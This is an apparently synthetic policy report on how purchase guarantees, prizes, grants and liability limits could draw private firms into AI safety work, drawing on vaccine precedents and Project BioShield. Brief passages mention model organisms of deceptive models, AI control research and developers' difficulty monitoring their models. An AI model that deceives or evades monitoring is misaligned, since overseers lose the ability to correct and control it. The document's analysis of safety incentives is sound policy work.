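# Government purchase guarantees and liability limits as incentives for private AI safety work

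## Why are AI safety tools undersupplied, and what could a government promise?

A government sometimes wants a product that no firm has a commercial reason to develop. It can promise to buy the product once it exists, or to limit the maker's legal liability. Governments have done one or both for vaccines, drugs against biological attack, anti-terrorism products and nuclear power. A newer question is whether these promises could also draw private firms into AI safety work.

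An AI safety tool is a product or service that makes AI systems safer or helps people check how safe they are. Examples include evaluations that test a model for dangerous abilities, monitors that track what a model does, and devices that verify what a computer chip is running. The obvious customers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

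The usual argument for government help is market failure. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) argues in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of project proposals, that markets tend to undersupply public goods, and that in the worst case a company's own incentive to prevent misuse could be tiny compared with the risk it imposes on everyone else. IFP cites Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme, as a precedent for speeding up a defensive technology. The market-failure argument is about what could happen, and it applies to some safety tools much better than to others.

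### Why the maker earns less than the public gains

Suppose an accident would do $100 billion of damage. A monitor that lowers its yearly probability by one percentage point saves the public about $1 billion a year in expectation. But a developer with $10 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so the monitor is worth at most $100 million a year to it as protection against lawsuits, and the monitor's maker cannot charge much more. Such a developer is judgment-proof, meaning it could cause more harm than its assets can cover. Victims bear the rest of the loss, according to an article in Lawfare. The gap between the monitor's value to the public and its value to the developer narrows as developers grow richer, and it may not exist for ordinary accidents, which a large company can pay for in full.

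Spillovers cut the return further. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) notes that alignment tools (techniques for making AI systems act as intended) lower the risk for every company that adopts them. This makes sharing them good for the public, but it also means nobody makes much money from them. Once a company publishes a finding, its rivals can use it for free. If the company keeps the finding secret, it may gain an edge, but other developers' systems stay as dangerous as before.

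Buyers also have trouble telling a good safety tool from a bad one. A tool meant to prevent a rare catastrophe will seem to work in almost every year, even if it does nothing. Some buyers may not want a demanding tool. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) warns that a developer has reason to design evaluations its own models will pass, and that an outside evaluator may be lenient with the companies that pay it.

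AI safety tools have very few customers, and those customers can build the tools themselves. This exposes an independent maker to hold-up, in which a dominant buyer forces the price down after the maker has paid to develop the tool. A maker who expects this may never start developing one.

Competition between developers may make these problems worse. In a submission to the US government, IFP (2025) says American developers are racing one another, so a company that spent enough to keep out the best state-backed hackers would risk falling behind. IFP calls this a clear market failure.

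### What sells already

Developers still pay for some safety work. Delaney and colleagues sort the commercial reasons for safety research into reputation, regulation and usefulness, and usefulness can be a very strong reason. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began as a safety technique, but companies adopted it because it made chatbots far more helpful. Work on reliability lets a developer sell to hospitals or factories, and filters against misuse protect the company from bad publicity.

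A developer's incentive to invest in security depends on the attacker. Developers have good reason to keep out ordinary thieves, but defending against a hostile state costs far more, and much of the benefit goes to the country rather than the company.

Weak returns are most likely for research whose results everyone shares, defences against rare catastrophes, and verification devices. Verification devices could still find some private buyers. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, expect that data centres could use such hardware to prove to clients that nobody had tampered with their workloads. But governments are the natural customer for other uses, and it is hard to see who else would buy. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives the examples of chips that attest to their own location, which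 would help enforce export controls, and checks on an agreement between the United States and China.

### A model of who pays for safety

The most detailed formal treatment is by Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*. The model has one provider of a language model and $m$ competing firms that build on it, for instance travel agencies that run a customer-service chatbot. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays, through lost reputation or a penalty. Events run in a fixed order:

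1. The provider decides how much safety training to pay for.
2. It bargains with each firm over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to add.
4. The firms compete by choosing how much to produce.

Firm $i$'s cost per unit is

$$c_i = a + \frac{b}{(k_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}$$

Here $n$ is the provider's safety data and $k_i$ is the firm's own. The exponent $\rho$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's data carry over to the firm's task. The constant $b$ is the cost of poor safety training, $\beta$ determines how fast more data reduce that cost, and $a$ is the cost that remains no matter how good the training is. Tsoy also assumes that access to the model never lets one firm drive the others out of business.

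Each firm adds to the provider's training until the total reaches $k_m = (\beta b A/\lambda)^{1/(1+\beta)}$, where $\lambda$ is the price of a unit of data and $A$ is how strongly the firm's profit responds to its own costs. Competition affects this total through $A$, because a firm with fewer accidents takes sales from its rivals. The firm counts those sales as a gain, but for the industry they are mostly a transfer. $A$ is therefore $(2+\gamma(m-2))/(2-\gamma)$ times the value that would maximise the industry's joint profit, where $\gamma$ runs from 0 to 1 as the firms' products become more alike. With five firms ($m = 5$), $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, this factor is 2.3, and the firms end up with about 1.5 times as much safety training as the industry would choose if it acted as one.

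More competition does not always increase safety, because it also lowers profits, and firms with lower profits invest less. Adding firms reduces $k_m$. Making their products more alike reduces $k_m$ at first and raises it only once the products are already close substitutes (with five firms, the turning point in the formula is at a $\gamma$ of about 0.82). A large number of firms can still raise total safety, because the provider then has more customers for the same training.

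The provider trains too little because its training helps all $m$ firms, but bargaining leaves it only part of the gain. If it charges subscriptions, has half the bargaining power, and $\rho$ is 0.5, it buys a quarter of the data the industry would want it to buy, as long as the firms still do some training of their own. The firms then fill the gap, each paying separately for work the provider could have done once. They would be willing to pay the provider for more, but they bargain after it has spent the money, much as in hold-up. Tsoy suggests that a subsidy to the provider could help. Fines and minimum standards also raise safety in the model, but they lower profits, and a very strict standard may push the provider out of the market.

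Tsoy's model is theoretical, with no data behind it, and explicitly leaves out catastrophic risk. It also has no independent toolmaker and assumes that whoever deploys the chatbot pays for its accidents. It therefore gives some reason to think that firms will pay for ordinary reliability but underfund safety work done once on behalf of many. It does not address rare disasters whose victims are outsiders.

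### What the companies published, and what has changed

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about improving human feedback and 24% were about interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. Another 13% were about robustness to unusual inputs, and 11% were about safety evaluations. One paper was about model organisms of misalignment, which are small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty in order to study them. They found no papers on safety between interacting AI systems or on control, meaning techniques that keep a model from doing damage even if it is inclined to.

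The researchers expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (AI built on fundamentally safer principles) to stay neglected. The pattern fits the market-failure explanation reasonably well, though the count of papers omits unpublished work and some relevant research at DeepMind. Commercial incentives also cannot explain everything, since most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, which the researchers suggest may reflect that company's values and history.

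The field has since grown a great deal. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on overlooked AI risks, counts about 600 safety papers at the leading AI conferences in 2022, or 9% of all papers, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. These figures cover all authors, including academics, so they don't show whether companies' priorities changed. (IFP's foreword gives a share of around 2%, presumably using a narrower definition.) IAPS (2025), which published the 2024 mapping, still listed multi-agent interaction, evaluation science and model security among the areas that private companies overlook.

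The case for subsidizing control tools has probably changed most. IFP writes in an August 2026 report that frontier developers already have difficulty monitoring and controlling their new models, and cites cybersecurity incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported. Developers with these problems have their own reasons to pay for monitors, so a subsidy now would risk buying what they were about to buy anyway. That was much less of a worry in 2024. In the same report, however, IFP still looks to government and philanthropy for verification technology.

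### The two kinds of promise

Push funding, such as a research grant, pays for work whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding pays only for a result. IFP's August report recommends both for verification, with push funding through research programmes at two federal agencies and pull funding through prize competitions.

A purchase guarantee is a pull incentive: any binding promise by a government to buy a product that does not yet exist, if the product meets stated conditions. An advance market commitment is open to any supplier that meets a published specification, at a price fixed beforehand, so the government must describe a good product before anyone has made one. An advance purchase agreement is a contract with one named firm, which means the government must pick a likely winner. Either can include milestone payments, which are parts of the price due before delivery, when the firm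 passes a development stage.

Ordinary procurement rules, unlike purchase guarantees, set conditions on AI that the government is already buying. They may create customers for a safety tool, but they do not guarantee its maker any sales. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours such rules as a middle path between doing nothing and regulating the whole industry, and argues that they could enlarge the market for outside audits.

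A promise about liability can take four main forms, which differ in who bears the loss. The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical case where a firm would normally owe 500 million dollars and can pay it.

| Form | The firm pays | The government pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability cap of 100 million: a legal ceiling on damages | 100 million | 0 | 400 million |
| Indemnity above 100 million: the government pays damages the firm would otherwise owe | 100 million | 400 million | 0 |
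| Safe harbour covering the claim: protection only for firms that meet stated conditions | 0 if it met them, 500 million if not | 0 | 500 million if it met them, 0 if not |
| Immunity: no claim at all | 0 | 0 | 500 million |

All four create a risk of moral hazard, which is taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss. Any programme of this kind is also open to capture, in which the firms it pays or regulates shape it to their own advantage.

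### Whose liability?

Protecting the maker of a safety tool and protecting the developer of the AI system are different policies, and they can have opposite effects.

If an AI monitor misses something, victims might sue its maker for many times what the product ever earned, so a small company may decide not to sell one at all. Limiting the maker's liability removes that obstacle. Victims can still sue the AI developer, so the developer still has a reason to buy a monitor and check that it works. The drawback is that the maker has less reason to test it.

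Shielding the developer from liability, by contrast, reduces demand for safety tools. In the earlier example, the monitor was worth up to 100 million dollars a year because it helped the developer avoid lawsuits. A developer with immunity would have only reputation, regulation and the monitor's usefulness as reasons to buy it.

A liability limit with conditions attached need not lower the price of safety tools. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, under government authority, certify frontier developers that choose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil suits for harm) over their customers' misuse of the models. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a discussion of the plan on the web forum LessWrong, a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent would lose this protection. The plan also allows a version covering only harms below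 some threshold, such as 500 million dollars of property damage. If certification required a working monitor, developers would have to buy one to keep their protection, and the monitor might sell for more than it did under ordinary liability. The monitor would sell for less if certification required only paperwork.

Developers' liability may directly discourage safety research in one way. Delaney and colleagues observe that a company that studies how its models go wrong creates evidence that it knew of the danger, which may make a court more likely to find it negligent. A safe harbour that kept such findings out of court would remove this disincentive, but the company would still have to pay for harm that victims could prove by other means.

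## How does a promise to buy change a firm's decision to invest?

A purchase guarantee raises the income a firm can hope for, but the firm must first spend its own money, and the income may never come. If the firm cares only about expected profit, it should invest when

$$p \times q \times d \times M \ge F$$

Here $F$ is the development cost, which for simplicity the firm pays in full at the start. The probability that the product works and meets the government's conditions is $p$, and the probability that the government then pays is $q$. The total margin on the promised sales, $M$, is revenue minus the cost of making and delivering the units. The discount factor $d$ converts later income into its value today. At a required return of 15% a year, a dollar that arrives in three years is worth $1/1.15^3$, or about 66 cents.

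A hypothetical device that verifies what an AI chip is running would cost 60 million dollars to develop and have a 30% chance of working, with sales coming after three years. The firm requires a 15% annual return, which makes a dollar received in three years worth 0.658 dollars today, and it sees a 90% chance that the government will keep its promise. $M$ must then be at least $60/(0.3 \times 0.9 \times 0.658)$, or about 338 million dollars. That is more than five times the development cost and would look like a huge profit to anyone who saw only the successes. But the firm has a 73% chance of losing its whole 60 million, and its expected return is exactly the 15% it requires.

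| Change to the example | Margin the government must promise (million dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | 338 |
| The chance of payment falls from 90% to 60% | 507 |
| The government pays half the development cost as the firm spends it | 169 |
| Three equal firms compete, and those that succeed share the sales equally | 463 |

The formula uses the firm's own estimate of whether it will get paid. A firm that sees a 60% chance of payment therefore needs the 507 million, even if the government was always going to pay. Taxpayers then spend an extra 169 million because the firm doubted the promise.

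If the government pays half the development cost up front, it can halve the promised payment, because the firm now risks only 30 million dollars. The government loses the other 30 million if the device fails. On average this can still save money, since the firm wants 15% a year for waiting and a government can borrow for much less. If the government borrows at 4%, the promise alone has an expected cost of about 81 million dollars in today's money, compared with 71 million for the grant and smaller promise together. A grant covering the full 60 million would cost even less. Pull funding can still be worth using because this comparison assumes that the government already knows which firm to fund and how likely it is to succeed, and often it doesn't.

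With three firms, the promise must rise to 463 million dollars because each firm has to allow for the chance of sharing the sales. At 338 million, only one of them would enter. The chance that at least one succeeds rises from 30% to $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, but total development spending triples from 60 to 180 million. Spending the extra 120 million to raise the chance of success by about 36 percentage points is justified only if a working device is worth more than about 336 million dollars today. The gain is smaller if the firms all rely on the same idea and would fail together.

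A purchase guarantee can reward speed by giving the first successful firm a larger share of the sales. When the British government arranged guaranteed purchases of a meningitis C vaccine in the late 1990s, the first firm to market got a contract for about 10 million doses, and the next two got 5 million and 3 million. *Promoting private investment in vaccine development* (2005), a report from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, describes this case and also cites evidence that drug companies respond to the size of $M$. In one study, a 1% larger potential market was associated with 4–6% more new drugs. Those were mostly ordinary markets, where a firm does not depend on one government's promise, so a guarantee of the same nominal size might attract less investment.

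### Why the promise must bind before the firm spends

Suppose the firm spends its 60 million dollars without a promise, the device works, and it is worth 400 million more to the government than it costs to make. The development money is already spent, so the firm would accept any price above production cost. If the two sides split the 400 million equally, the firm gets 200 million, but it needed well over 300 million to justify the risk. The project was still worth doing, because a 30% chance of 400 million in three years is worth about 79 million today, against a cost of 60 million.

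Hold-up can therefore stop a worthwhile project even if the government isn't greedy. In *Market Shaping to Combat Climate Change*, Arnesen and Glennerster give the example of an inventor of heat-tolerant sorghum, who would face heavy pressure after a large crop failure to sell the seed at cost or give it away. The Center for Global Development notes in a 2026 blog post that the capacity to make three billion COVID vaccine courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, while buyers paid between $6 and $40. Part of that gap is spillover, since vaccination also protects people who don't buy it. But a firm whose product would matter most in an emergency has good reason to expect a low price when one happens.

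A promise to buy cannot affect a firm's decision to invest if it comes after the firm has spent its money, and it may not help if the government can take it back. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) built the first formal model of advance market commitments in *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*. All three had advised on the first one put into practice, a $1.5 billion fund for pneumococcal vaccine that opened in 2009. In their model, a donor buys vaccine for a poor country and bargains with the firm after the firm has invested. If the donor can still spend the promised money on something else, the commitment adds nothing to the firm's incentive to invest. The donor keeps whatever it doesn't pay the firm, so it bargains as hard as it would without the commitment.

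The model's solution is escrow, an account that can pay for only one purpose. The firm can go to court if the donor tries to divert the money. The World Bank held the donors' money in trust for the pneumococcal fund, but few institutions can play that role. The Center for Global Development's blog post gives this as one reason why only a handful of advance market commitments have followed, along with their size and the time they take to design.

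### Products close to market

What a purchase guarantee has to pay for depends on how much development remains. A vaccine in late trials mostly needs factories. Let $c$ be the cost of producing a dose, $\kappa$ the cost of the factory capacity behind it, and $w$ the firm's share of the gains from bargaining. The firm pays the whole cost of capacity but gets only the share $w$ of what the capacity makes possible. It therefore stops building once another dose is worth only

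$$c + \frac{\kappa}{w}$$

to the donor. If the donor owned the firm, it would keep building until the value of another dose fell to $c + \kappa$. Suppose production and capacity each cost one dollar a dose and the firm has half the bargaining power. It stops at three dollars instead of two, and nobody makes the doses that were worth 2.50.

Kremer and colleagues find that a fund that tops up the price of each dose until the money runs out adds no capacity when there is a single supplier and interest stays in the fund. A bigger factory would only let the firm collect the same money sooner, which gains it nothing because unspent money grows at the same rate in escrow as it would in the firm's own account. The result also holds for several suppliers under the paper's bargaining assumptions, although intense competition for the money might change it. A permanent top-up would encourage the firm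 to add capacity, since each extra dose would bring in extra money, but few donors can commit to paying forever.

Tying the money to the amount supplied works better. Under the pneumococcal fund, a firm that committed to supply 30 million of the 200 million doses needed each year secured 15% of the money, so a larger commitment meant a larger payment as well as a faster one. In the model, this design does as well as the best permanent top-up. A contract that pays only if the firm delivers the full efficient quantity does better still, and can get that quantity even from a monopolist. Kremer and colleagues think the American government's 2020 contract with Pfizer, which promised about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses of its COVID vaccine, came close to this design.

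For AI, the capacity problem probably matters only for hardware. A software monitor costs almost nothing to copy, and in the model an advance market commitment for a finished product isn't worth offering when capacity is nearly free. A verification device needs production lines, and a firm with a fixed order for a million units could save money by building a small line and filling the order slowly.

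### Products nobody has invented yet

A firm that hasn't yet developed the product must decide whether to develop it at all, and only the total reward matters to that decision. The simple fund that did nothing for factory capacity can therefore be enough to get a product invented, though it may have to be large. If buyer and seller must still agree on each sale, they bargain over the fund too, and a firm with half the bargaining power keeps half of it. To leave the maker of the verification device with 338 million dollars, the government would have to lock away about 676 million, though it would get half of that back through bargaining.

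It is also much harder to specify a product that doesn't exist yet. Kremer and colleagues consider a firm that can either pay for real research or make something useless that technically meets the specification. A buyer that can reject the useless product by reading the specification strictly could also threaten to reject a good one to force down its price. If the buyer's money is stuck in escrow, it may be tempted to approve the useless product and split the fund with the firm, since otherwise neither gets anything. The firm then earns its share whether or not it does the research, so the fund gives it no reason to do any.

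One safeguard against buying a useless vaccine is to require a small payment from the country that would use it. The country, which doesn't share in the fund, has no reason to pay even a few cents for something useless, and without its payment the fund pays nothing. This safeguard requires a user who is separate from the buyer and can tell when the product is useless. Hospitals and health ministries can often judge a vaccine after some use, but users of a tool against rare AI catastrophes usually can't judge whether it works.

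Information about costs may be a reason to make the promise early. A firm with a nearly finished product knows what it will cost to make, and the government doesn't. The economists who advised on the pneumococcal fund couldn't narrow down the production cost by much, even after interviewing industry and consultants. A low-cost firm can then pretend its costs are high and keep the difference. Before development, neither side knows the production cost, so the government may avoid some of that overpayment. In the model, the saving can outweigh the extra research cost. However, Kremer, Levin and Snyder's *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), a shorter paper, points out that researchers with an early idea may know far more than the funder about whether it will work. Evidence from the pneumococcal fund can't show which effect is larger, because the fund targeted a vaccine already in late trials.

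### Guaranteeing a quantity or a price

In the Kremer, Levin and Snyder model, guaranteeing the quantity a firm can sell, rather than topping up the price of whatever it manages to sell, can reduce its investment in capacity. Suppose the firm has the right to sell up to a set number of doses at the subsidised rate, even if the donor objects, and the subsidy runs out after a few years. While the subsidy exceeds production cost, the firm loses money by refusing to sell, so the donor knows it will get the doses without offering anything more. The firm can therefore no longer credibly threaten to withhold them. If it had little bargaining power to begin with, it builds less capacity than it would have built with no programme.

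The guarantee works well when the guaranteed price covers the cost of capacity as well as production and the subsidy never runs out. The firm then doesn't need to bargain and builds capacity up to the guaranteed quantity. If a government promises to buy 10,000 devices at a price barely above their assembly cost, the firm has little incentive to build the capacity to make them.

A price cap can also increase investment. Without one, a firm may build a small factory to keep supply scarce and bargain for a higher price. Kremer and colleagues show that paying the firm a lump sum to accept a cap at full unit cost removes that motive. The firm must also accept a duty to supply, since otherwise it could refuse to sell until the buyer dropped the cap.

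Setting the guaranteed price too low is a worse mistake than setting it too high, because overpaying wastes some money but underpaying may mean there is no product. In *Advance Market Commitments*, Kremer and colleagues estimate that the pneumococcal fund's price of $3.50 a dose was better than $2 even if the lower price carried only a 4% risk that firms would refuse to take part. The exact percentage depends on what else the savings could have bought. The argument for a higher price is weaker when a product's benefits are modest, and it gives firms a reason to exaggerate the risk that they will refuse.

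### When pull funding beats push funding

The main argument for pull funding is that firms know their own costs and chances of success better than the government does. For example, suppose two firms are working on the same tool. Firm A would spend $20 million for a 10% chance of success, and Firm B would spend $50 million for a 50% chance. This example ignores the delay before payment. The government can't tell the firms apart, so it must make both the same offer.

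| Offer to each firm (million dollars) | Who takes part | Expected cost to the government (million dollars) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant of 20 | A | 20 | 10% |
| Grant of 50 | A and B | 100 | 55% |
| Prize of 100 | B | 50 | 50% |
| Prize of 200 | A and B | 120 | 55% |
| Grant of 12.5 plus prize of 75 | A and B | 70 | 55% |

A small grant attracts only firm A, the weaker firm, because it is cheaper to run. A prize of 100 million attracts only firm B, the stronger one, because firm A would have just a one-in-ten chance of collecting it. If the government wants firm A to try as well, it must double the prize, which overpays firm B. Grants are then cheaper than prizes for attracting both firms, and a mixture is cheaper than either.

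*Push and Pull Funding for Social Innovation*, a preliminary draft by Sayed and Snyder (2026), proves a general version of this. In its model, a government wants at least one success with some target probability, at the lowest expected cost, and each firm privately knows its own costs and chances of success. Except in boundary cases, the cheapest scheme includes some pull funding, and often some push funding too. If the government can use only one, pull funding is cheaper when there are many firms or the target probability is low, while push funding is cheaper when there are few firms or the target is high. This is because a very high target requires even the firms that are unlikely to succeed to take part, and no prize of reasonable size will persuade them. There may be few independent firms able to build AI verification hardware, which would favour including grants.

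Sayed and Snyder also find that a shared pot, split equally among the firms that succeed, minimises the money a government must raise in advance. If the government made a separate promise of 338 million dollars to each of the three makers of the verification device, it would have to raise 1,014 million. A shared pot of 463 million would attract the same three firms and have the same expected payout.

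The model assumes that firms spend grants as agreed and have the cash to compete for prizes, but neither is guaranteed. The paper cites an American aid programme that put $60 million of push funding into a malaria vaccine and lost some of it to diversion and theft. Pull funding avoids that problem, but the firm must finance all of the development itself. A start-up whose investors want 30% a year instead of 15% would need a promise of about $488 million for the verification device instead of $338 million. A firm that can't raise the device's $60 million development cost won't take part however large the promise is, and neither will an owner who could not survive losing that money, which is 73% likely. Milestone payments help such firms, though the government then pays for some projects that fail.

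According to the Center for Global Development, pull funding works well when the funder knows what it needs but not who can best supply it. The funder also needs an inexpensive way to recognise success. If a test wrongly rejected a third of working verification devices, the firm's chance of qualifying would fall from 30% to 20%, and the promise would have to rise from $338 million to $507 million. A test that passed bad devices would be worse, because it would attract firms that did not intend to make good ones.

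Arnesen and Glennerster show how hard it can be to define success. A prize for low-carbon cement might specify emissions, price and strength, and then go to a cement that sets too slowly for any builder to use. Adding a maximum setting time could exclude a much cleaner cement that was only slightly too slow. Kremer and Williams (2010), in *Incentivizing Innovation*, observe that prizes have tended to produce demonstration projects rather than products people can use at scale, and recommend paying only when a product also passes a market test. This test helps if the product has real users. Basic research often yields no product to test, and a sponsor can't specify an unknown idea in advance, so grants are usually better for it.

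A purchase guarantee can also be less suitable when the need is urgent. Arnesen and Glennerster report that economists who studied COVID vaccines advised against relying on an advance market commitment. Each day of the pandemic did so much harm that governments wanted firms to try even vaccines that were unlikely to work, and a price high enough to attract those firms would have been far too generous to firms with more promising vaccines. The economists recommended paying firms directly for factory capacity before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Some of the factories would be useless, but the successful vaccines would be ready to ship as soon as regulators approved them.

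## How many firms did Project BioShield attract, and why not more?

Project BioShield, an American programme created in 2004, promised to buy medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and tests for biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attacks). Three years earlier, letters containing anthrax spores had made 22 people ill, five of whom died. Drug companies had developed little against such attacks, and said this was because hardly anyone would buy the products. A new anthrax vaccine, like an AI verification device, had one obvious customer, the government. By May 2011 the government had given purchase contracts to eight firms, none of them a large drug company, and had cancelled the largest contract.

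### What the government promised

Congress usually funds programmes one year at a time. For BioShield, it set aside $5.593 billion in advance for 2004 to September 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's May 2011 report, *Project BioShield*. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) could sign a contract up to eight years before it expected delivery. It could also buy a product that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not yet approved, if the evidence suggested the agency would approve it within eight years.

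Each contract was an advance purchase agreement with a fixed quantity and price. Originally, HHS could pay an advance of up to 10%, but nothing more until the firm had delivered a substantial part of the order. If the firm missed its deadline, HHS could cancel and pay nothing.

The Congressional Research Service's earlier report *Project BioShield* (June 2007) distinguishes market risk, the chance that a firm develops a good product and nobody buys it, from development risk, the chance that the product fails. BioShield greatly reduced market risk but left development risk with the firm. In the formula from the previous section, a contract raised $q$, the chance of payment, but did not change $p$, the chance that the product works.

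The promise was weaker for a firm that didn't have a contract yet. Congress could take back any money HHS had not committed. Before a contract could be signed, the Department of Homeland Security also had to find that a particular agent was a material threat to the country, HHS had to decide that a countermeasure was necessary and suitable, and the White House had to approve the purchase. Homeland Security had made this finding for anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin and radiological or nuclear agents by about the time the programme began. It didn't add nine more, including Ebola and plague, until September 2006, so a company with an Ebola vaccine had no promise for the first two years.

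### Who won contracts

The Congressional Research Service lists these awards up to May 2011:

| Firm | Product | Doses | Value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaxGen | New anthrax vaccine | 75 million | 879 (HHS cancelled it in 2006) |
| Emergent BioSolutions | Existing anthrax vaccine | 28.75 million | 691 |
| Cangene | Botulism antitoxin and an anthrax treatment | 210,000 | 558 |
| Bavarian Nordic | New smallpox vaccine | 20 million | 505 |
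| SIGA Technologies | Smallpox drug | 1.7 million | 433 |
| Human Genome Sciences | Anthrax treatment | 65,000 | 334 |
| Akorn | Two treatments for radioactive contamination | 475,000 | 22 |
| Fleming Pharmaceuticals | Potassium iodide for children | 4.8 million | 18 |

Without VaxGen, the awards came to about $2.56 billion, and nearly half of that went to Emergent and Cangene. The government later depended heavily on Emergent and SIGA. Emergent's vaccine had been licensed in the United States since 1970, so 27% of the $2.56 billion bought a product that already existed. That purchase may have been sensible, but it provides little evidence about whether a guarantee can lead firms to develop a new product.

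### The VaxGen contract

VaxGen was a small Californian company that had never licensed a vaccine. The existing anthrax vaccine took six doses over 18 months, followed by yearly boosters, and the federal National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) wanted one that took no more than three. In 2002, NIAID began paying VaxGen and a British firm, Avecia, to develop one. In 2003, it gave both firms further contracts, worth $80 million for VaxGen and $71 million for Avecia, according to CIDRAP's *HHS to buy up to 75 million doses of new anthrax vaccine*.

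This was push funding, and NIAID planned to finish it before anyone placed a large order. But in November 2004, before NIAID had finished, HHS agreed to buy 75 million doses from VaxGen for $877.5 million (the Congressional Research Service reports $879 million), with 25 million due within two years. In its announcement, reprinted by Infection Control Today, HHS said the fixed price protected taxpayers against cost overruns.

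The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, investigated after the contract failed. When VaxGen won the contract, it was at least a year from completing mid-stage trials and had not finished testing whether the vaccine stayed stable in storage. Experts told the GAO that delivering 75 million doses in two years from that starting point was close to impossible for any company.

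GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) reports that HHS officials had put VaxGen's chance of success at 80–90%, without any objective test of how mature its vaccine was. A key VaxGen official put the chance at 10–15%. Industry experts thought a vaccine at that stage had about a 30% chance and was five to eight years from completion.

If we ignore the delay and the cost of making the vaccine, the contract's promise of $877.5 million was worth $702–790 million at HHS's estimated odds, but only $88–132 million at VaxGen's. The FDA estimated that developing a vaccine costs $500 million to $1.2 billion. HHS could therefore reasonably have believed it was offering enough money, but by VaxGen's figures the offer was far too low unless someone else paid most of the development cost.

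VaxGen may have signed because NIAID was paying for part of the work and because, according to its officials, it had counted on HHS to relax the timetable. Pull funding is worse at keeping out firms with poor chances if they expect the buyer to soften the terms later. VaxGen's low estimate may also partly reflect hindsight. HHS replied to GAO that the company's plans at the time of the award projected success, though a bidder has an obvious reason to submit optimistic plans.

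The conditions for acceptance were unclear too. The contract required a vaccine that was usable in an emergency, but the FDA did not publish guidance on what that meant until June 2005, seven months after the award. NIAID had assumed that such a product would be about 30% of the way to a full licence. After reading the guidance, it put the figure at 85–90%. VaxGen expected to need much more money for testing, but its contract was fixed-price and did not cover the increase.

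Meanwhile, HHS bought 10 million doses of Emergent's existing vaccine as a stopgap. The FDA told VaxGen in January 2006 that doctors would use its unlicensed vaccine only when the licensed one ran out. VaxGen believed this raised the standard its vaccine had to meet. HHS denied that the standard had risen but accepted that the new vaccine had become less likely to be used. HHS also blamed VaxGen for waiting until December 2005 to ask the FDA what data it needed.

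VaxGen never had more than 120 staff, and its chief scientific officer left during critical trials. In May 2006 HHS extended the deadlines by two years. In November the FDA blocked the next trial because VaxGen's data did not show that the vaccine would stay stable, and HHS ended the contract the following month.

HHS had paid VaxGen only $1.5 million under the purchase contract, according to GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2009). Payment on delivery had therefore protected taxpayers well, leaving aside NIAID's separate spending, but it had done much less for the public, which still had no new vaccine five years after the anthrax letters. HHS defended the early award by saying that Congress had designed BioShield for unfinished products and that the need was urgent. GAO replied that three years had passed since the attacks, long enough to assess the risks properly.

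### Few awards or few bids?

Only VaxGen won a contract, but four manufacturers had answered the request for proposals, according to HHS's reply to GAO. When the tender opened, an HHS spokesman knew of only two companies developing the type of vaccine it sought, VaxGen and Avecia, so at least two of the four bidders must have been other firms. Those firms may not have had a credible vaccine, since a firm can submit a proposal without having invested much.

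After cancelling the contract, HHS published a notice in May 2007 to find possible manufacturers. It expected to request formal proposals that July but did not do so until February 2008. Government Executive's *Lawmakers concerned over slow pace of anthrax vaccine acquisition* (2007) reports a September letter in which members of Congress asked how many firms had replied to the notice.

Two companies, Emergent and PharmAthene, announced they had bid. The official in charge spoke of "multiple offers" without giving a number, according to CIDRAP's *HHS evaluates proposals for new anthrax vaccine*. Both told BioWorld they knew of no other contenders. PharmAthene's candidate was the vaccine that NIAID had paid Avecia to develop.

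Taylor (2008), in *PharmAthene battles for anthrax vaccine bucks*, put the contract's value at up to $600 million for 25 million doses. That is $24 a dose, about twice the $11.70 that HHS had offered VaxGen, but there is no sign that it attracted more bidders. The total was smaller than VaxGen's, though, and the total is what matters for a product still in development. HHS eventually cancelled this tender too. BioWorld's report links the decision to the rule that a vaccine had to be ready for licensing within eight years. The government went back to offering development funding.

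One anthrax contract drew four bids and the next drew at least two. These figures cover a single product, so they can't be generalised to the whole programme. But they show that counting only the winners understates firms' interest, and that a promise to buy can attract several bids without attracting a firm able to deliver.

The government's own pace also limited the number of awards. In June 2007 HHS still had about $1.9 billion that it could commit by September 2008, so it was not short of money. Two years later, GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009) listed seven countermeasures in stock or under contract, all for the four threats that Homeland Security had identified by 2004 and none for the other nine threats.

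### Why large drug companies stayed away

The fullest account of industry's view is *Synthesis of Business Models and Economic and Market Incentives for Vaccines* (Guyton, McClellan and Li, 2010), which consultants wrote for an Institute of Medicine workshop after reviewing published work and interviewing people in companies, universities and government. They found that Project BioShield had mostly attracted small biotechnology firms. The main obstacle for larger firms was opportunity cost, the profit they would give up by taking scientists off other projects. Someone at a leading drug company said that the word "biodefense" would never appear in its corporate strategy.

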